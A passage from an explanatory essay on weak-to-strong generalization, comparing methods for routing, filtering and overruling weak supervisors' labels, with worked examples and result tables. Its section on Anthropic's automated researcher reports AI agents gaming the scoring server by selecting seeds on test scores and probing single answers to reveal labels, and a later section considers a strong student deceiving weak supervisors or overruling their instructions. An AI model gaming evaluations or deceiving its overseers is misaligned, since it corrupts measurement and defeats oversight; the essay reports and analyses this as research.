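3. The method assigns one specialist to each example, using the student's current answer as a guide.
4. Two consistency checks discard suspicious labels.
5. The student trains on the labels that remain, and the process returns to step 2 for the next level.

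Like Dawid and Skene's method, this alternates between estimating the answers and estimating whom to trust. The assignment rule in step 3 is

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; p(z \mid x)\; p(\hat y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the example, $\hat y$ is the student's answer and $z$ is a specialist. The first factor is the probability that the example belongs to the specialist's area. It can come from a separate domain classifier, or the developer can set it to the same value for all specialists. The second factor is the probability that the specialist assigns to the student's answer. The rule selects the specialist with the largest product.

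Suppose the student sees a photograph of a husky and answers "wolf". An animal specialist gives "husky" a probability of 0.6 and "wolf" 0.3, while a vehicle specialist gives "wolf" 0.01. If the first factor is equal for both specialists, the question goes to the animal specialist, and the training label becomes "husky". The student's answer only had to be in the right general area for the specialist to correct the details.

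This works because "wolf" belongs to one specialist's area, which isn't true of an answer like "yes". If the biology and law supervisors disagree on a yes-or-no question and the first factor is equal, the rule always picks the one that agrees with the student. The student therefore gets a correction only when both supervisors contradict it.

A domain classifier would help. Suppose it gives a 95% chance that the question is about biology and a 5% chance that it is about law. If the biology supervisor gives the student's answer a probability of 0.1 and the law supervisor gives it 0.6, multiplying by the domain probabilities gives 0.095 and 0.03. The rule now chooses the biology supervisor, which overrules the student. But the developer then needs a good domain classifier, because for yes-or-no questions the classifier mostly determines which supervisor is chosen.

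### Two checks on each label

Even the right specialist can give wrong labels. A common remedy is to estimate what share of the labels are wrong, then drop that share, starting with the labels furthest from the student's predictions. Liu and Alahi found that existing methods for estimating this share were far off for weak supervisors, because they rely on the models or the examples being independent.

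They compare several models' answers instead. For each specialist, they train a local student, a version of the strong model that learns only from that specialist. A label must then pass two checks. The first compares the specialist's label with the local student's prediction, and the second compares the local student's prediction with that of the main student, which covers every area.

The standard is loose, requiring only agreement within the top three classes in the experiments. Each round therefore discards only the most suspicious labels, and the method relies on repeated rounds to remove more.

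### What the image experiments found

Liu and Alahi's first experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The supervisors were versions of AlexNet and the student was a much newer vision model, DINOv2. The researchers divided the classes equally among two specialists (500 each), then four (250 each), then eight (125 each). They trained the student's final layer on 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

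With a perfect router, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' combined accuracy by more than 5 points, and the gains had not levelled off at eight specialists. When the student assigned the questions instead, accuracy improved by about two thirds as much. In the biology and law example, two thirds of the possible gain over supervisor 1 would make the labels 85.3% accurate, which is equivalent to misrouting 13% of the questions.

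Training on the better labels also produced a better student. With eight specialists and both checks, the method beat training on a single supervisor by more than 15% in PGR. The checks improved the result in every configuration Liu and Alahi tried.

However, routing by class reveals part of the answer. Sending a photograph to the specialist for the right 125 classes rules out the other 875, which would help even if that specialist had no special skill. Sending a question to a law supervisor doesn't reveal whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so perfect routing probably helps more on ImageNet than it would with human specialists of similar quality.

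The second experiment is closer to human specialisation. DomainNet contains the same kinds of object in six styles, so a picture's style doesn't reveal what it shows. The first level had two specialists, one for clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and one for infographics, paintings and photographs. The second level had six, one for each style. The method beat the single-supervisor baseline by 17% in PGR when supervisors gave only their chosen class, and by 14% when they also gave probabilities. Going from two specialists to six helped, especially when the checks were in use.

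In both experiments, the researchers created the specialists by splitting a dataset, by class or by image style. The specialists' areas had clear boundaries and together covered everything, which is unlikely for a group of human experts. Liu and Alahi did not test language and say it is unclear how well their findings would carry over to it.

### One weight for each supervisor

A simpler approach is to learn how much to trust each supervisor overall. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues do this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* with a method called RAVEN. The student trains on a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities, and the weights $w_i$ change during training. For image classification, the quantity that training reduces is

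$$\text{loss} = \sum_i w_i C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the average mismatch between supervisor $i$'s labels and the student's predictions, and the weights add up to 1. Training alternates between improving the student's fit to the labels and moving weight towards the supervisors with the smallest mismatch.

At the start, this could favour whichever supervisor resembles an untrained student. RAVEN therefore begins with equal weights and trains only on questions where all the supervisors agree.

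Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Its average PGR with three supervisors was 16.1%, compared with 10.4% when the supervisors were weighted equally and 1.8% with a single supervisor. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to show which supervisor that was.

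Their theoretical explanation assumes that the supervisors' combined answer usually matches the best supervisor's answer. This is plausible when the supervisors are similar, but it fails in the example with five subjects, where the supervisors that are nearly guessing often outvote the specialist.

A single weight per supervisor also can't assign different questions to different supervisors. If RAVEN favours supervisor 1 for its biology labels, it also gives more weight to that supervisor's poor labels on law. Jeon and colleagues tried a separate weight for each supervisor on each question, but average PGR fell to 11.7%. They suggest that so many weights are hard to optimise. Calculating the weights from an embedding of each image worked about as well as using one weight per supervisor.

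These results provide little evidence about routing between real specialists. In most of the experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random training seed, so they had no deliberate specialities for a router to use.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, combine supervisors without routing or learning their weights. The researchers set the weights in advance, and the student learns to predict the range of the supervisors' opinions. For each possible answer $k$, it produces a positive number $\alpha_k$ that works like a count of votes. Counts of 2 and 2 predict an even split, as do counts of 50 and 50, but the larger counts express much more certainty that opinion is evenly divided. If a supervisor gives answer $k$, the main part of the loss is

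$$\ln \alpha_0 - \ln \alpha_k$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the total of the counts. This part depends only on the proportions, so a second term penalises large counts for other answers. That should keep the student uncertain when its supervisors disagree.

Cui and colleagues designed this for people with different opinions, and applied it to science questions and to picking out details in commands to a home assistant. It makes less sense when one supervisor knows the answer and the others are guessing, because the guesses aren't differing opinions that the student should learn.

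Jeon and colleagues compared all of these methods, and the table gives the PGR in per cent. In the first column, the supervisors were specialists trained on different cameras, hospitals or periods. In the last two columns, the task was to judge the sentiment of product reviews written by unfamiliar reviewers.

| Method | Specialists, unfamiliar images | ImageNet | Reviews, Llama student | Reviews, Qwen 7B student |
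|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | −2.1 | 61.0 | 10.9 | 30.4 |
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 62.0 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong | 7.8 | −24.0 | −28.7 | −43.0 |
| Co-supervised learning | 1.1 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 28.3 |
| RAVEN | 10.5 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 85.9 |

Co-supervised learning did best on ImageNet and helped the Llama student on reviews, but did slightly worse than a single supervisor for the Qwen student. This is some evidence that it can work on text, though Jeon and colleagues had to adapt it, and their specialists covered different groups of reviewers rather than different subjects.

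The team that designed RAVEN ran this comparison and wrote its own version of the Bayesian method, so that method's very poor scores need independent confirmation. RAVEN's 74.6% for the Llama student on reviews corresponds to an accuracy gain of only 3 points, because the supervisors were just 4 points below the ceiling.

### Specialists who compare behaviour

When people give feedback by comparing two examples of an AI system's behaviour, the system often trains on a model of their preferences. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) points out that the reliability of this feedback depends on both the person and the part of the task. Standard methods nonetheless treat all of it as equally reliable.

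They model a person's chance of preferring the first example as

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true values of the two examples and $\beta$ is the person's expertise. If the first example is better by 2, a person with a $\beta$ of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, while a person with a $\beta$ of 0.1 chooses it 55% of the time. Usually $\beta$ is the same for every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave each of four simulated teachers a $\beta$ that was high for one kind of comparison and fell away for others.

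They then trained simulated robots on two tasks, choosing either a random teacher or the most expert one for each comparison. Choosing the most expert teacher raised the average score from 259 to 890 for walking and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart. The improvement in walking is clear, but the improvement in balancing is only suggestive because those scores varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations above 330.

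These figures show how much perfect routing helps, because the researchers could read each teacher's expertise directly. They acknowledge that this is impossible with real people, and that estimating expertise looked difficult in their early attempts.

### Routing between several strong teachers

Developers now use routing to combine several specialist models into one. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is ln 2, or 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to write that token. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with this technique.

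These teachers need not be weaker than the student. The *MOPD-Router* experiments used teachers with 4 billion parameters and students with 4 billion or 1.7 billion, so the results are evidence about routing but not about learning from weak labels.

The usual method assigns each prompt to a teacher by domain, so a mathematics teacher scores the whole answer to a mathematics question. *MOPD-Router* instead gives every teacher a weight at every token. Its best weighting rule, ExpertAlign, compares how specialist training changed the teacher's predictions with how the teacher would change the student's. The teacher gets more weight if both changes go in the same direction, because its correction then probably comes from its speciality, and no weight if they go in opposite directions.

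The researchers trained students on prompts in mathematics, code and following instructions. The table gives their average score on nine tests, in per cent.

| Routing method | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.1 | 36.0 |
| Equal weights | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| By prompt domain | 37.5 | 50.6 |
| By prompt domain, with balanced training | 39.1 | 52.4 |
| By token, favouring the most confident teacher | 37.5 | 50.5 |
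| By token, ExpertAlign | 40.2 | 54.6 |
| ExpertAlign, one set of weights per answer | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| ExpertAlign, teacher from the prompt's domain only | 37.8 | 51.8 |

Routing by token scored 2.7 and 4.0 points higher than routing by prompt domain. The leads shrank to 1.1 and 2.2 points when domain routing balanced the amount of training between domains.

Teachers from other domains were surprisingly useful. Under ExpertAlign, they received more than half of the weight in each domain, and excluding them lowered the average by 2.4 and 2.8 points. But all three teachers started from the same capable model, so a code teacher was presumably still good at mathematics. A law supervisor that is 55% accurate in biology would be much less useful on biology questions.

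Confidence was a poor guide to which teacher to use. The mathematics teacher was consistently more confident than the other two, so the router tended to choose it whatever the student was writing. Putting the teachers' confidence on a common scale helped only slightly. A developer who routes questions to the most confident person could similarly favour someone who is always sure.

ExpertAlign would be hard to use with human supervisors because it needs predictions from before the teacher's specialist training. It also measures whether a correction reflects the teacher's speciality, which doesn't guarantee that the correction is right.

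Even perfect routing by domain can leave the student worse in one of the domains. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student that started with 41.0% medical accuracy. Training with only a medical teacher raised this to 47.9%. Training on medicine and mathematics together instead lowered it to 39.5%, even though the medical teacher scored every medical answer. Mathematics and code didn't interfere with each other in this way.

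This happens because the teachers' corrections all change the same student, even though each question goes to only one teacher. Tian and colleagues reduced the interference by also scoring each answer with the other domain's teacher. They strengthened a correction when both teachers' scores supported it, weakened it when the scores disagreed, and removed part of any update that conflicted with the other teacher's update. Medical accuracy rose to 48.2%, and mathematics accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.6%.

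The medical teacher was larger than the other two and had a separate training history, so the interference may have come from differences in style rather than subject. Either way, a developer who adds a specialist has to test the student in the other domains too.

### Questions that span domains

Some questions span more than one specialty. Whether a hospital was negligent in prescribing a drug may depend on both biology and law. Suppose each supervisor is right 90% of the time in their own specialty and 55% of the time in the other. Suppose also that an answer is right only if both parts are right, and that mistakes on the two parts are independent. Either supervisor alone would be right 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the time. If the biology supervisor handled the medical part and the law supervisor the legal part, they would be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

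Strong teachers can be routed in a similar way, token by token. In one example from *MOPD-Router*, the mathematics teacher's weight peaked during a calculation, the code teacher's rose while the student checked the result with a program, and the instruction-following teacher's rose when the student formatted the answer. A human supervisor can't score every token, so someone would have to divide the question into parts, route each part and combine the answers. Mistakes in dividing the question would add to mistakes in routing.

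A similar problem arises when a question compares two examples of behaviour from different teachers' areas, since both teachers may be unable to compare them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call these "inter-domain queries" and tried to avoid them by asking about pairs of similar examples. This raised the walking robot's score from 890 to 950 but lowered the balancing score from 756 to 580, possibly because very similar examples teach the system little. When they also favoured pairs on which the preference model was uncertain, the scores were 939 and 794. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Avoiding inter-domain queries also leaves the system without direct feedback on how behaviours from different areas compare.

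### Questions no specialist can answer

Even a perfect router is limited by the accuracy of the best supervisor available for each question. Suppose the developer adds 2,000 chemistry questions on which both supervisors are 55% accurate. With perfect routing, overall label accuracy is now 84.2%. Leaving out chemistry would restore accuracy to 90% but reduce coverage to 83.3%.

If the student has no chemistry labels, good labels in biology and law may not make up for them. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) reports that different capabilities stay fairly independent when a student learns them from weak labels.

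A router needs to be able to leave a question unassigned. The assignment rule in co-supervised learning can't do this, because it picks the specialist with the largest product, and one product is always the largest. If one specialist gives the student's answer a probability of 0.02 and the others give it 0.01, the rule still assigns the question to that specialist, and only the consistency checks can then reject the label.

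Those checks work well when the specialist's mistake conflicts with the students' own predictions. They can miss a mistake that the students have already learned from the same specialist, and they can discard a correct label that the students haven't yet learned enough to predict. This problem arises whenever students are used to check the labels they learn from, and it matters most on questions where the developer has no better supervisor.

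## Letting the student's own knowledge decide when to overrule the supervisor

The methods described so far mostly rely on estimates of how reliable the supervisor is. A developer can also judge whether the student can already answer correctly, and let it overrule the supervisor where it can. Co-supervised learning uses the student's answer to choose between supervisors, whereas the methods in this section use it to replace or correct the supervisor's label.

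### Two questions about each label

The predictors in *Trust Functions* estimate only whether the supervisor knows an answer, not whether the student does, but a label's value depends on both. Labels are most valuable when only the supervisor knows the answer. If both know it, the label is right but teaches the student little. If only the student knows it, a wrong label can do harm. If neither knows it, there is no good answer to train on.

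Developers can use a score for the student's knowledge to find the questions where they don't need the supervisor, but not to tell whether the supervisor is right on the rest.

On the 4,000 law questions, the supervisor is 55% accurate and the student 70%. Suppose a score splits the questions into 2,000 that the student gets right 90% of the time and 2,000 that it gets right half the time, while the supervisor is 55% accurate on both groups. Using the student's answers for the first group and the supervisor's labels for the second gives 1,800 + 1,100 = 2,900 right labels, or 72.5%. That is only slightly better than using the student's answers throughout, because the supervisor is just five percentage points more accurate than the student on the second group.

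### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues built an early version of this idea into the training loss:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\bigr)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which pulls the student's prediction towards a target. On a yes-or-no question $x$, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 or 0. The cut-off moves so that exactly half of the questions in each batch count as "yes", which assumes that the two answers are equally common. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

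Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. Even if the supervisor were certain of "no", the target would be 0.75. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, no single label can make the target favour the opposite of the student's rounded answer. The student can still change its answer by learning from other questions, but the supervisor's direct influence is greatest at the start.

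With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few of the most successful cases their predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched their training labels. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because the loss favours the student's predictions, which are less likely to be better than the supervisor's labels when the two models are close in ability.

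The confidence loss also works only if the student isn't already imitating its supervisor, because it reinforces the student's predictions even when they are copies of the supervisor's answers. When Burns and colleagues tested copying by putting the supervisor's answer into each question, average PGR with the confidence loss fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Another weakness is that rounding treats a student's low-confidence answer the same as a certain one. The same $\alpha$ applies to every question, whether or not the student has any relevant knowledge.

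### Predicting what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li of Alibaba, makes the decision separately for each question. The method works as follows:

1. The student answers questions from ARC, a science dataset with checked labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a classifier, built on the student model itself, to predict the mark from the question. Its score is called P(IK), the probability that "I know".
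3. On the dataset of interest, the student's own answer replaces the weak label wherever the score is above 0.8.
4. The researchers adjust the remaining weak labels towards the labels of similar questions.
5. The student trains on the mixture, while the classifier continues to train on ARC.

The adjusted label in step 4 is

$$l' = 0.9\,l + 0.1\sum_j a_j\,l_j$$

where $l$ is the original weak label, $l_j$ is the label of another question in the same batch, and $a_j$ is larger for questions whose embeddings are more similar. Some of those neighbours carry the student's own answers, so its knowledge spreads a little to questions it can't answer. The effect on any one label is small. A label of 0.4 can rise to 0.46 at most, and only labels between about 0.44 and 0.56 can move to the other side of 0.5.

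Lang and colleagues used Qwen-14B as the student and two supervisors, the old and very small GPT-2 and the stronger Qwen-1.8B. The datasets were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense questions about a story). The table gives the supervisor's accuracy, and all other figures are PGR in per cent. The best-alternative column shows the highest result from six baselines, which include ordinary training and the confidence loss.

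| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Best alternative | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
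| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 44.6 |

The selective method has the highest accuracy in every row, but the margins are small. It leads the best alternative by about 1 point on SciQ and CosmosQA, and by 0.06 points on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the BoolQ student reached 68.6%, 21 points below the 89.9% it could reach with correct labels.

Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from selection. The classifier gives the student training on checked ARC labels, which the baselines didn't have. With the Qwen supervisor, Lang and colleagues also tried training the classifier without using it to choose labels. PGR was then 64.4% on SciQ, 33.1% on BoolQ and 29.7% on CosmosQA. This achieved about three quarters of the method's gain over ordinary training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. A fairer baseline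 would train the student directly on the ARC answers.

### How well the student's self-knowledge transfers

The classifier was trained only on ARC, so its scores on other datasets test whether the student's knowledge of its own limits carries over to new kinds of questions. Here is its AUC on each dataset, alongside the AUC of a classifier trained on that dataset's own checked labels.

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ARC |
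|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Lang and colleagues describe this as decent generalisation, which is fair for the first three datasets. But on maths the ARC classifier was no better than chance, and they didn't test the full method there. The two datasets with the worst transfer were also the two hardest for the student, so the classifier was least reliable where a mistaken claim to know would be most likely.

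It is also unclear what the score measures. Each item pairs a question with a proposed answer, and the student judges whether the answer is correct. Of the six examples the paper prints, the three with scores of 99.6% have correct proposed answers, and the three with scores around 13% have near-misses, such as "acid snow" for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. The paper describes the low-scoring items as harder, but the classifier may partly be detecting whether the proposed answer looks right, and six examples are too few to tell.

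### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much larger search for ways to train on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could propose methods, run experiments and share findings with each other, and a remote server returned the PGR of each submission.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chatbot replies, judging whether a maths solution is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat task. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four known methods on it, including training on only the most confident labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined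 work, which cost about $18,000.

Four of the methods they found select, reweight or correct the supervisor's labels:

| Method | Use of the student's own knowledge | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an unsupervised probe | Gives more weight to labels that match a signal inside the student | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels from a noise model | Combines the student's opinion with each weak label | 0.78 |
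| Overlap density | Keeps labels that fit the student's internal picture of the data | 0.75 |
| Confidence-based curriculum | None; uses the supervisor's confidence | 0.68 |

The probe looks for a direction in the student's hidden states along which "A is better" and "B is better" get confident, opposite scores. This requires no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "A is better", so the agent picks the end that agrees with the supervisor on most questions. Labels get a high weight if they match the probe and a very low one if they contradict it. The student trains briefly on a sample drawn with those weights. A second stage then makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. That stage uses no labels, so the 0.93 doesn't measure the effect of reweighting alone.

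Overlap density keeps the half of the labels that score highest on four combined signals. A label scores well if a simple model can predict it from the student's embedding of the question, if similar questions have the same label, if the question has many close neighbours, and if the supervisor is fairly but not extremely confident. Like a consistency filter, the first two signals remove isolated mistakes but can easily keep systematic ones.

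The curriculum trains first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident in, then on all of them with smaller steps. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the best of the researchers' baselines, one of which was a confidence filter. This suggests that using doubtful labels late may be better than dropping them, though the agents had many more attempts at tuning than the researchers did.

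### A noise model for each question

The method with posterior labels shows most clearly how a student can overrule a supervisor. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it estimates how often an observer errs, but it lets the error rates vary by question.

1. Before any training, the student says which of two replies, A or B, is better. The agent asks with several prompts and in both orders, and takes the average difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. This gives a starting probability that A is better.
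2. For each question, the agent records four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average opinion, how much that opinion varied between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. It fits a model that turns these features into two rates: how often the supervisor says "A" when A is better, and how often it says "A" when B is better. It doesn't know which reply is better, so it chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, allowing for both possibilities.
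4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the starting probability with the weak label.
5. It makes the resulting probabilities sharper where the evidence is strong and softer where it is weak, and trains the student on them.
6. It re-estimates the supervisor's error rates using the trained student's predictions, computes new labels and trains again. There are two such rounds.

Suppose the student starts with a 70% probability that A is better and the supervisor says "B". The result of step 4 depends on the rates from step 3:

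| Supervisor says "A" when A is better | Supervisor says "A" when B is better | Probability of A after the supervisor says "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 60% | 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

In the middle row, for example, the supervisor labels B as better 40% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better. The probability of A is therefore 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.54, so the student narrowly keeps its preference for A. The same label from a reliable supervisor makes B more likely, while a label from a supervisor that is guessing leaves the probability of A at 0.7.

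### Why 0.97 is probably too high

The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so the test scores guided their search. Some agents openly exploited this by training with many random seeds, keeping the model with the best score and using it to train the next generation, or by changing a single answer to see whether the PGR rose, which reveals the correct label. Other shortcuts bypassed the supervisor. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and on the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

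Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries of this kind. But even with obvious cheating disqualified, choosing between methods by their test scores tends to favour those that happen to suit the test questions.

Transfer to the other two tasks is better evidence. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code. We should expect this failure from any method that lets the student overrule the supervisor, because the student's judgements make the labels worse when it doesn't know the answer.

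The team also applied the noise model to preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, although the team tried only the simplest way of eliciting those preferences.

### The circularity objection

These methods use the student's own knowledge to judge the labels meant to correct it. If the student is confidently wrong, they discard the supervisor's correction and train the student on its own mistake.

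In the law example, the student answered 2,000 questions with 90% accuracy, so it was wrong on 200. If the two models err independently, the supervisor was right on 110 of those. Replacing all 2,000 weak labels with the student's answers still improves the labels overall, because it reduces the number of wrong ones from 900 to 200. But it also discards the 110 labels that could have corrected the student's mistakes. After training on its own answers, the student will probably become more confident in all 200 mistakes.

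The noise model has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Leaving the features aside, suppose that on some group of questions the student is 90% sure of A, while the supervisor says "A" only 30% of the time. The model's rates have to reproduce that 30%. If A is better on 90% of these questions, the supervisor can be saying "A" on at most a third of that 90%. The model therefore treats the supervisor as usually wrong, and after the supervisor says "B", it still gives A a probability of at least 86%. This would happen even if the supervisor were always right. The accuracy of three independent observers can be estimated by comparing them, but here there are only two, and the calculation takes the student's starting probabilities as given.

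A student whose aims differ from its developer's is a harder case. A score like P(IK) estimates whether the student can answer correctly, but a student that can may still choose not to. It might answer science questions honestly and still misreport whether its own code is safe. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that strong models may deceive weak ones and that their classifier might not be robust to this. In their plan for using weak supervision, Burns and colleagues assume that the pretrained student has no long-term goals of its own and so no reason to deceive.

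A developer could look for both problems by checking a sample of the questions on which the student overruled the supervisor. In the law example, if the answers are yes or no, there would be 920 such questions, and the supervisor would be right on about 12% of them. But checking them requires someone who can tell whether the student or the supervisor was right. Without such a person, the developer can't measure the method's success and has to take what *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls a "leap of faith on generalization".

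### Pointing to the task

The usual reply is that if the student already has the relevant ability, as Burns and colleagues argue, the labels only have to indicate which of its ideas to apply. The supervisor then doesn't need to correct the student question by question.

In the earlier example of ten legal topics, the student learned nearly all of the rules from labels that were only 60% accurate, as long as the errors were scattered.

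*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed the supervisor. Its method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, which tends to happen when all the labels follow a single idea. Training on these labels matched training on correct ones for judging maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. At guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people, so a human supervisor's corrections would mostly have made the model worse.

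The reply depends on the student having the right idea and on the supervisor's labels matching that idea better than the alternatives. Suppose the student could be following either of two rules, which give different answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the supervisor is 90% accurate on the other 800. If the supervisor's labels match the right rule on 60% of the 200, its overall accuracy is 84%. If a bias makes them match the wrong rule on 60% of the 200 instead, its accuracy falls only to 80%, but the labels now match the wrong rule better than the right one.

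Methods without a supervisor can also learn the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of them, including the kind of probe that Anthropic's agents used. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On comments from a news site, they tended to detect toxicity whatever the prompt asked about. Neither training on correct labels for an easier task nor combining that training with the unsupervised methods reliably prevented such failures. Choosing the end of a probe that agrees with the supervisor wouldn't help either, because neither end of a scale of political leaning means "true".

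### Values and preferences

The reply is weakest where the right answer depends on what someone wants. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this with an imagined person who prefers poems that mention the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model couldn't infer that preference from its own idea of a good poem. A supervisor's labels would have revealed the preference even with many mistakes, but a student confident in its own judgment could have overruled them.

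The approach may still work for some preferences. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with labels from their method. Another Anthropic model, trained to score replies, rated it about as highly on average as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code. Pretraining data contains a great deal about what people generally find helpful, so a pretrained model's own label may be a better guide to the common view than a single annotator's. The paper's test on ordinary chatbot replies used the majority vote of four people as the correct answer, which favours a student that can already predict the common view.

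This method causes trouble when the developer wants something that differs from the common view. Suppose a hospital wants its assistant never to suggest a dose, even a correct one, so its staff mark down every reply that contains one. If the student rates those replies as helpful, it will confidently disagree with a cluster of labels, and this pattern looks the same as a cluster of supervisor errors. Overruling the labels would remove the hospital's instruction from the training data.

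Burns and colleagues assume that future models will have a concept such as honesty in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. They also assume that developers can make a superhuman research model safe enough to use without first settling hard questions about human values. If either assumption is false, a student could be right about every fact and still be wrong to overrule its supervisor.

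A developer could let the student overrule labels only on factual questions, but many labels mix facts with preferences. An annotator may reject a chatbot's reply because it contains an error, is too long or is rude, and the label alone doesn't show why.

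## What the student learns about questions with no trusted label

However a developer chooses which labels to trust, people will also ask the student questions like the ones left out. A student trained only on biology labels may have to answer questions about law. Its answers to those depend on how its training data differs from the questions people ask it.

### Two ways for training to differ from use

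The chance of finding question $x$ with label $y$ in a training set is the product of two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Wrong labels change the second factor, the relation between question and answer, which is called concept shift. Dropping questions changes the first factor, the mix of questions, which is called covariate shift. The table shows both shifts for the running example, in which 40% of the questions in use are about law.

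| Labels the student trains on | Law's share of training | Wrong labels in biology | Wrong labels in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| Biology only | 0% | 10% | none left |
| Those above the 90% confidence cut-off | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Those a perfect filter would keep | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping every label preserves the mix of questions but includes the wrong labels, which is pure concept shift. A perfect filter, which keeps exactly the correct labels, removes the concept shift but leaves law underrepresented. Any real filter leaves some of both problems. The confidence cut-off halves law's share of the training set, and two in five of the remaining law labels are wrong. Filtering also makes the training set easier, because confidence filters drop hard questions and trust functions tend to select easy ones.

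Covariate shift is often a milder problem than wrong labels. If the student learns a rule from the remaining questions that also holds for the missing ones, it loses nothing. But covariate shift can also do as much damage as wrong labels. Suppose the supervisor answers "liable" to all 400 questions on negligence and is right on 220 of them. A perfect filter keeps those 220, all labeled "liable". A student that learns to answer "liable" to every negligence question fits all of its training labels but gets 180 of the 400 questions wrong, and it would have learned the same rule without the filter.

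### Covered and uncovered questions

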